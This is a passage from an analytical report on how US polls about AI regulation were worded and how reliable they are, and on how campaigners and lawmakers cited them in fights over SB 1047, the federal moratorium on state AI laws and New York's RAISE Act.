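A fuller argument about China can change more minds. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked Americans about AI policy before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. After this one-sided preamble, 33% wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible, but two-thirds still didn't choose that option. The project calls the change a "14% increase", which presumably means a rise of 14 points from 19%.

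Answers also depend on whether people picture a pause in one country or everywhere. YouGov's preamble in 2023 described the letter's proposal as "world-wide", which removes most of the worry about falling behind. CBS News and Quinnipiac asked only about companies in the United States, and majorities still wanted those companies to slow down or stop. Neither pollster reminded people that Chinese companies might continue. This omission could matter for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would apply in the United States and direct the government to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with such agreements.

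The argument about jobs is less useful to opponents of a pause. Economists may argue that a halt would reduce investment and employment, but many Americans expect AI to take jobs. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 61% called mass unemployment a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, while 70% called faster economic growth a good reason to develop it. A pollster who mentioned "the effect on jobs" without explanation could raise support for a halt as easily as lower it.

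None of these polls asked people whether they would support a halt that had a specific, serious downside. A pollster could do this by describing the same halt to four random groups. The first group would read only the description. The second would also read that the halt might last ten years, the third that Chinese companies would continue, and the fourth that some new medical treatments would arrive later. The drop in support in each of these three groups, compared with the first, would show how much the majority depends on people not having thought of that downside.

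## Would support survive counterarguments and a real vote?

Even a fairly worded poll question can draw answers from people who had no opinion until they were asked. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. If many answers about AI are non-attitudes, a determined opposition campaign could undo the majorities in independent polls as easily as those in advocacy polls.

### Opinions about a law that doesn't exist

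The political scientist George Bishop once asked Americans whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist. A third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item about his work. Schuman and Presser got similar results with real bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have known them. In both sets of experiments, the share who gave an opinion fell from about a third to about one in ten when interviewers first offered people an easy way to say they had none. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policies that didn't exist.

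Indifference also explains some effects of wording. In the 1940 experiment, more people wouldn't allow speeches against democracy than would forbid them. Hippler and Schwarz studied this gap in four experiments with 1,008 German adults, reported in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*. They argue that people with no strong feelings say no to both questions because they don't want to forbid something or to endorse allowing it. A poll on whether the government should "allow" superhuman AI would therefore probably find more opposition than one on whether it should "forbid" it, even if the two samples had identical views.

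YouGov tested how much wording can change people's answers on a subject that few people follow, Britain's membership of the European Convention on Human Rights. One random group read that Britain should leave "so that it can better control who comes in and out of the country", and 38% agreed while 41% disagreed. Another group read that Britain should stay so that everyone could enjoy legal protection of their rights, and 61% agreed while 21% disagreed. With a neutral question, 20% wanted to leave and 48% wanted to stay. Net support for leaving was therefore −3 points with the argument for leaving, −40 with the argument for staying and −28 with the neutral question.

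In a separate YouGov experiment, agree/disagree questions raised the share who thought the government was doing too little for Ukraine from 17% to between 22% and 24%. That increase is close to the 8 points of acquiescence that Schuman and Presser's question about crime implied. It suggests that acquiescence alone is too weak to create the large majorities in AI polls, but that giving respondents a one-sided reason could shift answers much more.

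AI is more familiar to Americans than an invented law, though many still know little about it. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 31% of adults had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, and 35% about the concerns it raises.

A rough calculation shows how much non-attitudes could matter. Suppose a share m of respondents made up their answers and all of them said yes. If s is the measured support, then support among people with real opinions is

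real support = (s − m) / (1 − m)

If a third of respondents did this and all of them chose the supportive answer, removing them would lower AIPI's 86% for an off switch to 79%. Support for national security testing in the same poll would fall from 59% to 38.5%, with 34.5% opposed, so it would no longer have a majority. This is the worst case for advocates, because people who make up answers don't all make up the same one. But it shows that a majority of 59% is more vulnerable to non-attitudes than a majority of 86%.

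### What happens to large majorities at the ballot box

Many American states let voters decide on proposed laws directly, so researchers can compare polls with votes. Jonathan Robinson of the political data firm Catalist and the political scientists John Sides and Christopher Warshaw matched about 200 ballot measures with estimates of opinion on the same subject in the same state. Robinson explained the results to Grossmann in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (2022).

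Proposals with higher estimated support in the polls tended to get a larger share of yes votes. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.7, which would be very unlikely if most people had answered at random. But the most popular proposals lost the most support when put to a vote. The researchers estimated that 86% of Nevadans wanted background checks on all gun sales, the same share that wanted an off switch in AIPI's poll. In 2016, 50.4% of Nevada voters approved such a law.

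Support for conservative proposals shrank too. Laws requiring parental consent for a minor's abortion were popular in surveys but got less support at the ballot box. Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) concludes that issue polls aren't substantially biased towards either party. But they overstate support for popular changes in general, and AI regulation is a popular change.

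Part of the reason is status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. When Robinson's team reminded respondents that a policy would change current law, fewer supported it. Most of the lost support came from people who had been unsure or only weakly in favour, who were probably the most likely to have had no real opinion. Still, Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) conclude in *Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments* that this bias explains only some of the gap and doesn't always work in the expected direction.

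Opposition campaigns probably explain some of the rest. In 2020, Illinois voted on whether to let the state tax higher incomes at higher rates. Supporters had about $60 million to spend, and spring polls put support at two-thirds. City Journal's *Ballot Initiatives Go Bust* reports that opponents warned the proposal would eventually lead to broader tax increases, and that it got 45% of the vote, though one autumn survey had still predicted 55%. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz argue in *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (2021) that arguments against a measure work better than arguments for it because people give more weight to negative claims. In their view, uninformed voters don't simply start from "no".

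Surveys also overstated the vote for Washington's carbon tax. A 2019 analysis of why, quoted in the Jabberwocking blog post *Surprise! Surveys Are “Unreliable Guides” to Actual Voting Patterns*, estimated that support was 20 points lower in Washington than among people with similar ideology and demographics in other states. A plausible reason is that Washingtonians had lived through the campaign.

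All this supports the critics, but a measure can still pass with a smaller majority than it had in the polls. After one article used gun measures to question issue polling, a reply in The Hill pointed out that background checks had won in three of the four states that voted on them. Robinson suggests that true public opinion probably lies somewhere between the poll and the vote.

Sixty percent support for an AI bill in a poll is not a safe majority. If support fell as much as it did in Illinois between the spring polls and the vote, it would end up below 40%. The industry has the money for an opposition campaign, and most voters have never heard the arguments it would use. Legislators, not voters, usually decide on these bills, but a legislator who expects such a campaign has good reason to discount the poll.

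Status quo bias would work against a new licensing law, but it could also help supporters of regulation when a proposal would abolish existing rules. If Congress proposes to override state AI laws, for example, voters who are unsure may prefer to keep those laws.

### The Maryland survey

Pollsters can imitate a campaign by giving people the arguments before asking for their view. In the tobacco industry's polls that Marshall collected, the answers people gave after hearing arguments usually predicted the vote better than the answers given before. In the poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, net support for the bill's side fell 22 points as respondents read more arguments and learned who was on each side.

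The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation used a more thorough version of this method with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. The first proposal would require testing of AI systems that make important decisions about people. Respondents rated five arguments for it and five against it as convincing or unconvincing, read the proposal again, rated how acceptable it was from 0 to 10, and then said whether they were for or against it. Some of the opposing arguments came from the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF, and experts from both sides reviewed the text.

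The table shows the results for all six proposals. The 2024 figures come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which compares them with an earlier survey.

| Proposal | In favour, 2025 | In favour, 2024 | Found arguments for it convincing | Found arguments against it convincing |
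|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test decision-making AI before use | 79% | 81% | 77–84% | 59–69% |
| Audit decision-making AI already in use | 78% | 77% | no separate arguments | no separate arguments |
| Disclose training data to the government on request | 74% | 72% | 78–80% | 59–66% |
| Label deepfakes | 80% | 83% | 83–84% | 53–57% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 84% | 82% | 53–56% |
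| Treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 81% | 74–81% | 60–64% |

Every proposal had at least 75% support among Republicans and 76% among Democrats. Republicans were slightly more favourable than Democrats on five of the six proposals, although in other polls Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to say the government has done too little about AI. Support was lowest among independents, ranging from 61% to 75%.

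This is probably the best evidence for the advocates. Respondents read serious objections, most found them at least somewhat convincing, and large majorities still chose regulation. Better-educated people were also more supportive, with 93% of people with postgraduate degrees supporting testing before use, compared with 75% of people with no more than a high school education. We would expect the opposite pattern if the majority came from uninformed people saying yes.

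However, the programme asked for a verdict only after presenting the arguments, so we can't tell whether support rose or fell to reach 79%. It also gave no "not sure" option. On the 0-to-10 scale, 70% rated mandatory testing above 5, while 15% chose 5, which the programme labelled "just tolerable". More than half of those who chose 5 must have been among the 79%, unless people who had rated the proposal below 5 ended up supporting it.

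Many respondents found arguments on both sides convincing. They read an argument that it was better to be cautious even if this hindered innovation somewhat, and 84% found it convincing. They then read an argument that the private sector could address the risks faster than the government, and 64% found that convincing. At least 48% must have found both convincing (84 + 64 − 100). They may have been open-minded or inclined to approve of whatever they read.

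The arguments weren't perfectly matched either. Supporters could cite a faulty program that wrongly accused people of fraud and insurers that wrongly denied patients treatment. Opponents had no comparable story, though a real campaign against the bill would find one, such as a patient who died while regulators were testing a diagnostic tool.

Four of the six proposals deal with loans, hiring, medical claims and fake videos, and one of the others is about the data used to train decision-making systems. None would license the largest AI models or pause their development. The survey shows that support for regulating familiar harms can survive counterarguments, but it doesn't test support for the policies that groups worried about catastrophe want most.

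Critics could also object that this method finds agreement on nearly everything. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found that majorities of both parties in one competitive Colorado district agreed on 98 policies across fourteen issues. That could mean voters in the two parties agree more than politicians admit, that the programme chooses moderate proposals, or that its format encourages people to say yes.

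### Deliberation in Colorado

Deliberative polling is a harder test of support. A random or representative group takes a survey, studies a briefing, discusses the proposals, questions experts who disagree with each other, and takes the survey again. Stanford's research centre CDDRL describes a project of this kind in which 1,545 people in four countries discussed how AI chatbots should behave.

Support for a policy doesn't always survive a discussion of its costs. Colorado Politics (2026) reports on an American deliberation in which 62% of Democrats initially wanted the government to fund a bond for every newborn child, but only 21% did after discussing the costs. Critics suspect that support for AI regulation would fall in the same way.

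In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method on Colorado's AI law, which covered software that makes decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Control groups of 273 and 67 people didn't deliberate, so the researchers could separate the effect of the discussion from that of events in the news.

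The lab's overview doesn't report how opinions changed, so it supports neither side of the dispute. Given the group sizes, and assuming equally weighted respondents, the difference between participants and controls has a margin of error of about ±9 points nationally and ±18 in Colorado. Measuring each participant's own change is more precise. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that Colorado has since narrowed the law under pressure from a federal lawsuit and a presidential order. The participants therefore discussed stricter rules than the ones the state kept.

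### How easily do arguments about AI change minds?

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal experiment. About 570 Americans in four rounds estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Each then read one argument, rated it, and gave a second estimate.

In the first round, every argument for AI risk came with counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change. If people who changed were equally likely to move in either direction, a split this uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. AI Impacts removed the counterarguments for the main round, where 20% of the 500 people raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The average rose by only about 1.3 points.

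The first round gives the critics some support, because it suggests that a reply can cancel or reverse the effect of an alarming argument. But the second round is evidence against the idea that a short, frightening preamble can create strong beliefs about extinction. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective, which is surprising because pollsters and campaigners so often cite experts. A commenter suggested that people lowered their estimates because the argument gave the experts' estimate as about 5%, which was lower than many respondents' own answers.

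AI Impacts calls the survey "small and scrappy", and the responses to its control argument are another reason to treat the answers with caution. The control was only a claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production, but respondents rated it the third most compelling argument that AI threatens humanity. Their answers also depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button, so many people apparently had no stable estimate to report. The experiment didn't ask about regulation, and a person can want safety tests without having any idea how likely extinction is.

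In a larger experiment, reported in *Persuasion with Precision*, the communications consultancy Teneo randomly divided 2,004 British adults into a control group and five groups that each read about 150 words in favour of AI. In the control group, 45% supported increasing the use of AI in the UK. The table shows support in the other groups.

| Argument people read | Support for more use of AI | Change from control group |
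|---|---|---|
| AI will improve public services | 56% | +11 |
| AI will make everyday life easier | 52% | +7 |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% | +3 |
| AI can make people better off | 46% | +1 |
| AI can be safe, with rules and safeguards | 45% | 0 |

With about 330 people in each group, the margin of error on each change is about 7.6 points, so only the first result is statistically significant. It remains significant after accounting for the five arguments Teneo tested. People who liked that message mostly mentioned shorter waits and less paperwork in the National Health Service.

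Of the people who read the safety argument, 63% found it believable and 60% found it relevant, but it didn't raise support. Since an argument can be rated highly without raising support, the opposing arguments in the Maryland survey may have tested people's views less than their high ratings suggest.

Teneo advises companies on communications, so it benefits if clients believe the right message can win people over. Its experiment is still fair, but it measured support for using AI, not opposition to regulating it. Someone who wants AI to shorten hospital waiting lists may also want regulators to test it first. Teneo also asked for people's views immediately after they read the text.

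Some effects last longer. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 workers. Reading about the benefits of AI made sceptics more willing to let governments use it, and reading about risks such as racial bias made people less willing. The changes were still measurable days later. Working for an algorithmic manager did not change people's political views about AI. These results suggest that many people hold sincere opinions about AI that either side could still change.

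### Did AI change votes in the 2026 midterms?

People can support a policy firmly and still not care enough to vote on it, as AIPI's polling on SB 1047 and the Seismic Foundation's surveys suggested.

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 fit this pattern. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that economic issues concerned voters most in NBC's exit polls. Worries about AI's effect on jobs or electricity bills could have influenced some of those voters, but there is little sign that AI safety policy decided many races. This supports the critics' argument, since a politician who ignores 80% support for safety testing may lose very few votes.

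But even a small group can matter in a close race. If 3% of voters chose a candidate because of AI policy, and 80% of them preferred the candidate who supported regulation, that candidate's lead would grow by 1.8 points (3 × (0.80 − 0.20)), assuming these voters would otherwise have split evenly.

Data centres mattered much more directly. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local contests. The side that wanted limits won all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones.

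These results are good evidence that the public's unease about AI goes beyond polls. They are weaker evidence of support for AI safety laws, because people can oppose a data centre over noise, water or electricity prices without any view on how companies should test their models. The contests also probably took place where opposition was already strong. Status quo bias helps the people who want to ban a new data centre, because a ban keeps their neighbourhood as it is. A ballot measure requiring safety tests for AI models would have to win without a nearby building project to motivate voters.

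## How did lawmakers and campaigners use the numbers?

Campaigners on both sides cited polls to lawmakers throughout the fights over AI laws. Lawmakers cited them less often, and sometimes without giving the sponsor, the question or even a percentage. There is little public evidence that a poll changed anyone's vote, but politicians seldom admit to following polls, so their silence doesn't rule it out.

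### California: from 77% to "overwhelming"

In June 2024, a month after David Binder Research's survey, Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that 77% of likely voters supported SB 1047. Politico named the pollster and the client but didn't print the question.

Economic Security Project Action used the same figure in September to press Governor Newsom to sign the bill. It named David Binder Research but not the client, and said its own YouGov poll, which it disclosed paying for, "echo[ed]" the earlier result. Two co-sponsors of the bill had asked almost the same one-sided question, so the similar results were weak confirmation. The group also cited a Latino Community Foundation survey in which 75% of the state's Latino voters supported the bill.

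Senator Wiener's office gave much less detail, writing in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support", without giving a percentage, pollster or date. The office repeated the sentence in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

Calling support for the bill "bipartisan" exaggerated the results of at least one poll. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024), 44% of Republicans supported the bill in July, 33% opposed it and 23% weren't sure. Wiener's office added that tech workers were more likely than the general public to support the bill. That claim probably came from the same poll, where the difference was 5 points. His press releases didn't mention the Chamber of Commerce's poll, which had found more opposition than support, though he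 had good reason to reject it.

When the Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 to 15, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the "vast majority of Californians" supported it. His organisation had paid for the 77% poll, but the press release quoting him, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, doesn't mention this. After the veto, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said the vast majority wanted leaders to prioritise AI safety, which was a safer claim because someone could agree with it and still oppose the bill.

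The polls can't explain the bill's strong early support. The state Senate first passed it by 32 to 1 on 21 May, while David Binder Research was still interviewing people. After a summer of mostly favourable polls and organising by opponents, the final Senate vote was 29 to 9. The opponents' arguments seem to have persuaded more senators than the polls did.

### The Chamber's rival poll

Opponents of SB 1047 responded to the favourable polls by calling them biased and commissioning their own. The California Chamber of Commerce said it was leading a coalition of business groups against the bill in *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill*, published on 9 August 2024. Bold Decision began interviewing voters for the Chamber the same day.

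Rosenblatt addressed his memo on the results to "Interested Parties". He printed the full question and the interview dates, but didn't name the Chamber as the client. A careful reader could have spotted the slanted wording without knowing who had paid for the poll.

Politico's newsletter reported the Chamber's result before the full survey was public, so readers couldn't at first check what voters had read before opposing the bill. According to The American Prospect, the newsletter did acknowledge that other polls had found very different results.

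### Newsom's veto

Newsom didn't mention polls when he vetoed the bill. He objected in his veto message that rules for only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

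Newsom could therefore side with the majority who supported regulation in general while rejecting the bill that pollsters had asked about. A governor can do this more easily when many voters know a bill only from a pollster's short description.

He also came close to arguing that public opinion shouldn't decide the matter. He wrote that a California-only approach might be justified but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Wiener appealed to expertise in his response too, saying that some of the world's leading AI experts had helped write the bill.

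Newsom was under pressure from people he had more reason to listen to than pollsters. The American Prospect reports that eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged him to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi came out against it the next day. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended during the pandemic. The startup accelerator Y Combinator hired another lobbyist with close ties to the governor.

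None of this proves why Newsom vetoed the bill. In the podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein mentioned Newsom's national ambitions as a possible motive, but doubted that even rereading the veto message repeatedly would explain the decision.

### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. A week later, Common Sense Media published a poll to persuade the Senate to remove the provision. The group had already led a coalition of 77 organisations against it that month. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports the results from 1,022 voters surveyed by Echelon Insights.

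Common Sense Media listed several measures of opposition to the moratorium, and the most prominent was the least reliable. It found that 81% agreed with a statement that AI was exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", which is itself an argument against the moratorium. When Echelon asked about including the moratorium in the budget bill, 59% were opposed. This lower figure is more believable because it is close to the 55% opposition that the Institute for Family Studies found in June.

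Other results were more useful for lobbying. Republican voters opposed the moratorium by 50% to 31%, and 52% of all voters said it made them less likely to support the budget bill. But voters who already disliked the rest of the bill could give that answer too, so it doesn't show that the moratorium was reducing support for Republicans.

It is hard to find a member of Congress who publicly cited this or any other poll in the moratorium fight. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had led much of the opposition. Her press release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, cites no poll but credits 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.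 State officials had their own reasons to object, because the Senate version made states choose between enforcing AI laws and receiving federal money for broadband.

According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, said the vote reflected the moratorium's unpopularity among voters and state leaders of both parties. Political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst were more careful about crediting public opinion. In their April 2025 poll, 58% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, wrote that lawmakers were aligned with the majority "whatever motivated" them.

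The last days of the negotiations suggest that specific objections mattered more than polls. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to a compromise with a five-year moratorium and exceptions for laws on children's online safety and people's likenesses. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that she backed out less than 24 hours later. She told the Senate that it had "proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology".

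Meanwhile, critics had attacked the compromise's wording. *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection of statements on the Commerce Committee's website, includes a warning from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the moratorium could still apply to the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee law against unauthorised AI imitations of people's voices. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had drafted the new language without consulting it.

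Public opinion can't have changed much in a day, but these objections were new. Common Sense Media probably had more influence because it was a children's group rejecting a deal on child safety than because it had sponsored a poll.

The 99 to 1 vote also makes opposition look stronger than it was. Once the compromise had collapsed, the provision was certain to lose, so its supporters had little to gain by voting for it. The vote came during a 27-hour session on the budget bill, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Supporters of overriding state laws tried again within months.

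### New York's 84%

Supporters of New York's RAISE Act cited a number whose origin is less clear. On 9 June 2025, the pollster Matthew Shelter wrote in the Empire Report, a New York political news site, that 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill and 8% opposed it. His article, *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act* (Shelter, 2025), is labelled "sponsored content". Shelter gives the survey dates and the sample (1,002 registered voters, surveyed online by his firm, Beacon Research), but he doesn't give the question or say who paid for the poll or the article.

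His description of the bill may indicate how the poll question was worded. He mentions tests for risks such as disruption of the power grid, followed by "reasonable safeguards" or action by the attorney general. The co-sponsors' polls on SB 1047 described that bill in almost the same way and found support of 77% and 78%. If Beacon Research asked a similar question, the 84% measures support for a bill with no apparent drawbacks.

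One set of results is also hard to reconcile with the total. Shelter reports support of 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. Suppose these groups made up 60%, 14% and 15% of the sample. The remaining 11% would then need to support the bill at a rate of

(84 − 0.60 × 90 − 0.14 × 97 − 0.15 × 79) / 0.11 ≈ 42%

That is far below the figure for any group in the article. A different racial mix would change the result, but the gap is large enough to suggest an error in one of the figures.

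Shelter, who had worked for the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee for years, presented the poll as a reason for legislators to vote for the RAISE Act. He wrote that 64% of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who backed the bill, while 4% would be less likely. The legislature passed it that month.

In October, Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that polling showed "84% of New Yorkers" backed the legislation, without naming the pollster, Beacon Research, or mentioning that it had surveyed only registered voters.

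The bill's sponsors relied on other arguments in their official statements. In July, *Sam Altman is Right* (Gounardes and Bores, 2025) quoted the OpenAI chief executive's warning about AI and biological threats. In December, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) cited an international report by AI experts. Neither statement mentions a poll. That month the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, published a letter from parents to Governor Kathy Hochul that doesn't mention a poll either. The parents, some of whom had lost children, wrote about social media, chatbots and self-harm.

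Opponents mostly ignored the poll. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called for a veto because it thought the bill was vague and raised free speech concerns. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, appealed directly to voters. Transformer found that the group had spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The group's Google advertisements about the RAISE Act appeared more than 6 million times.

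Hochul signed the bill on 19 December after negotiating changes. The legislature's version included fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, which the final law cut to $3 million. The original also barred a company from releasing a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The authors' list of the final law's requirements doesn't include that ban. An 84% majority may have made it harder to veto the bill outright, but it gave Hochul little guidance on provisions that many respondents had probably never heard of.

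### Polls in two congressional districts

In 2026 the Tech Oversight Project used polls to pressure two members of Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working on a bill to override state laws on the development of AI models. The group had already brought together more than 40 organisations to urge Trahan to reject any deal that included state AI laws. In May it surveyed both members' districts with the polling firm PPP, and on 4 June it published the results in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026).

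| Result | Obernolte's district | Trahan's district |
|---|---|---|
| Likely voters surveyed | 866 | 637 |
| Oppose weakening state laws on catastrophic risk | 56% | 63% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who would weaken them | 43% | 58% |
| Oppose weakening state chatbot laws | 58% | 71% |
| Less likely to support a candidate who would weaken them | 53% | 66% |

The group disclosed its role, gave the dates and linked to the full results. But its summary leaves out how many people supported the members' position. "Weaken" is also how opponents describe the bill, and it is as loaded as "block" was in the Institute for Family Studies' questions.

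Another result from Trahan's district had less to do with AI policy. The Tech Oversight Project reported that 51% had serious concerns about her backing policies also supported by technology executives, whom it described as funders of President Trump's ballroom and campaign. Trahan is a Democrat, and that description could worry many voters in her district whatever the policies were.

The answers about future candidates are also poor predictions of votes. A Democrat who would never vote for Obernolte can still say that weakening AI laws makes them less likely to vote for him. At least 13% of respondents in his district (56 − 43) opposed weakening the catastrophic risk laws without saying they would hold it against a candidate. The published summary doesn't show whether those who would hold it against a candidate might otherwise have voted for Obernolte.

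### What each version left out

The table shows how much information readers received with each figure. "By link" means that the full survey was a click away.

| Figure | Who published or repeated it | Sponsor | Question | Interview dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% for SB 1047 | Politico, June 2024 | yes | no | "recent" |
| 77% for SB 1047 | Economic Security Project Action, September 2024 | pollster only | no | "earlier this year" |
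| 59% for SB 1047 | Future of Life Institute, July 2024 | yes | by link | by link |
| "Overwhelming" support for SB 1047 | Senator Scott Wiener's office, August 2024 | no | no | no |
| 46% against SB 1047 | Rosenblatt, August 2024 | no | yes | yes |
| 59% against the moratorium | Common Sense Media, May 2025 | yes | in part | no |
| 84% for the RAISE Act | Shelter, June 2025 | no | no | yes |
| 84% for the RAISE Act | Transformer, October 2025 | no | no | no |
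| 56% and 63% against weakening state laws | Tech Oversight Project, June 2026 | yes | by link | yes |

People who repeated someone else's poll usually dropped the question, which tells readers more about a result than the sponsor's name does.

### Was AIPI's polling "instrumental"?

AIPI makes the boldest claim about the influence of polls. In its fundraising appeal on Manifund, it says its polling "has been instrumental in getting policymakers to take AI risk more seriously". It also says it has delivered the results directly to senior policymakers in both parties, who received them well. It doesn't name a policymaker who changed position or a bill that passed as a result. AIPI also had a reason to emphasise its success, because it was seeking money for more work of this kind.

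As its main example of progress, the appeal says that very few people in Congress were discussing superintelligence or loss of control at the start of 2025, and that more than 30 members have since done so publicly without dismissing the idea. AIPI claims "substantial credit" for much of this change, but the turning point it mentions is testimony to Congress by its president, Mark Beall, rather than a poll. AIPI also had private access to lawmakers, and AI systems were becoming more capable, so it is hard to isolate any effect of the polls.

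SB 1047 is a clearer test because AIPI made a specific demand. After its early August 2024 poll, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, told policymakers to take note of an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill without Anthropic's proposed changes. Wiener made many of those changes anyway. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which Wiener could cite to a governor who worried about harming the industry. In this case, Anthropic's objections had more influence on the bill than the majority in AIPI's poll.

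Still, polls may have influenced lawmakers in ways that left no public record. A legislator who already likes a bill may vote for it more readily after learning that most constituents agree, and then explain the vote by talking about experts or children. The Chamber of Commerce evidently thought polls mattered, since it paid for one rather than ignore AIPI's. An account from a lawmaker or staff member who changed position after seeing the numbers would be better evidence for AIPI's claim, but AIPI's appeal doesn't include one.
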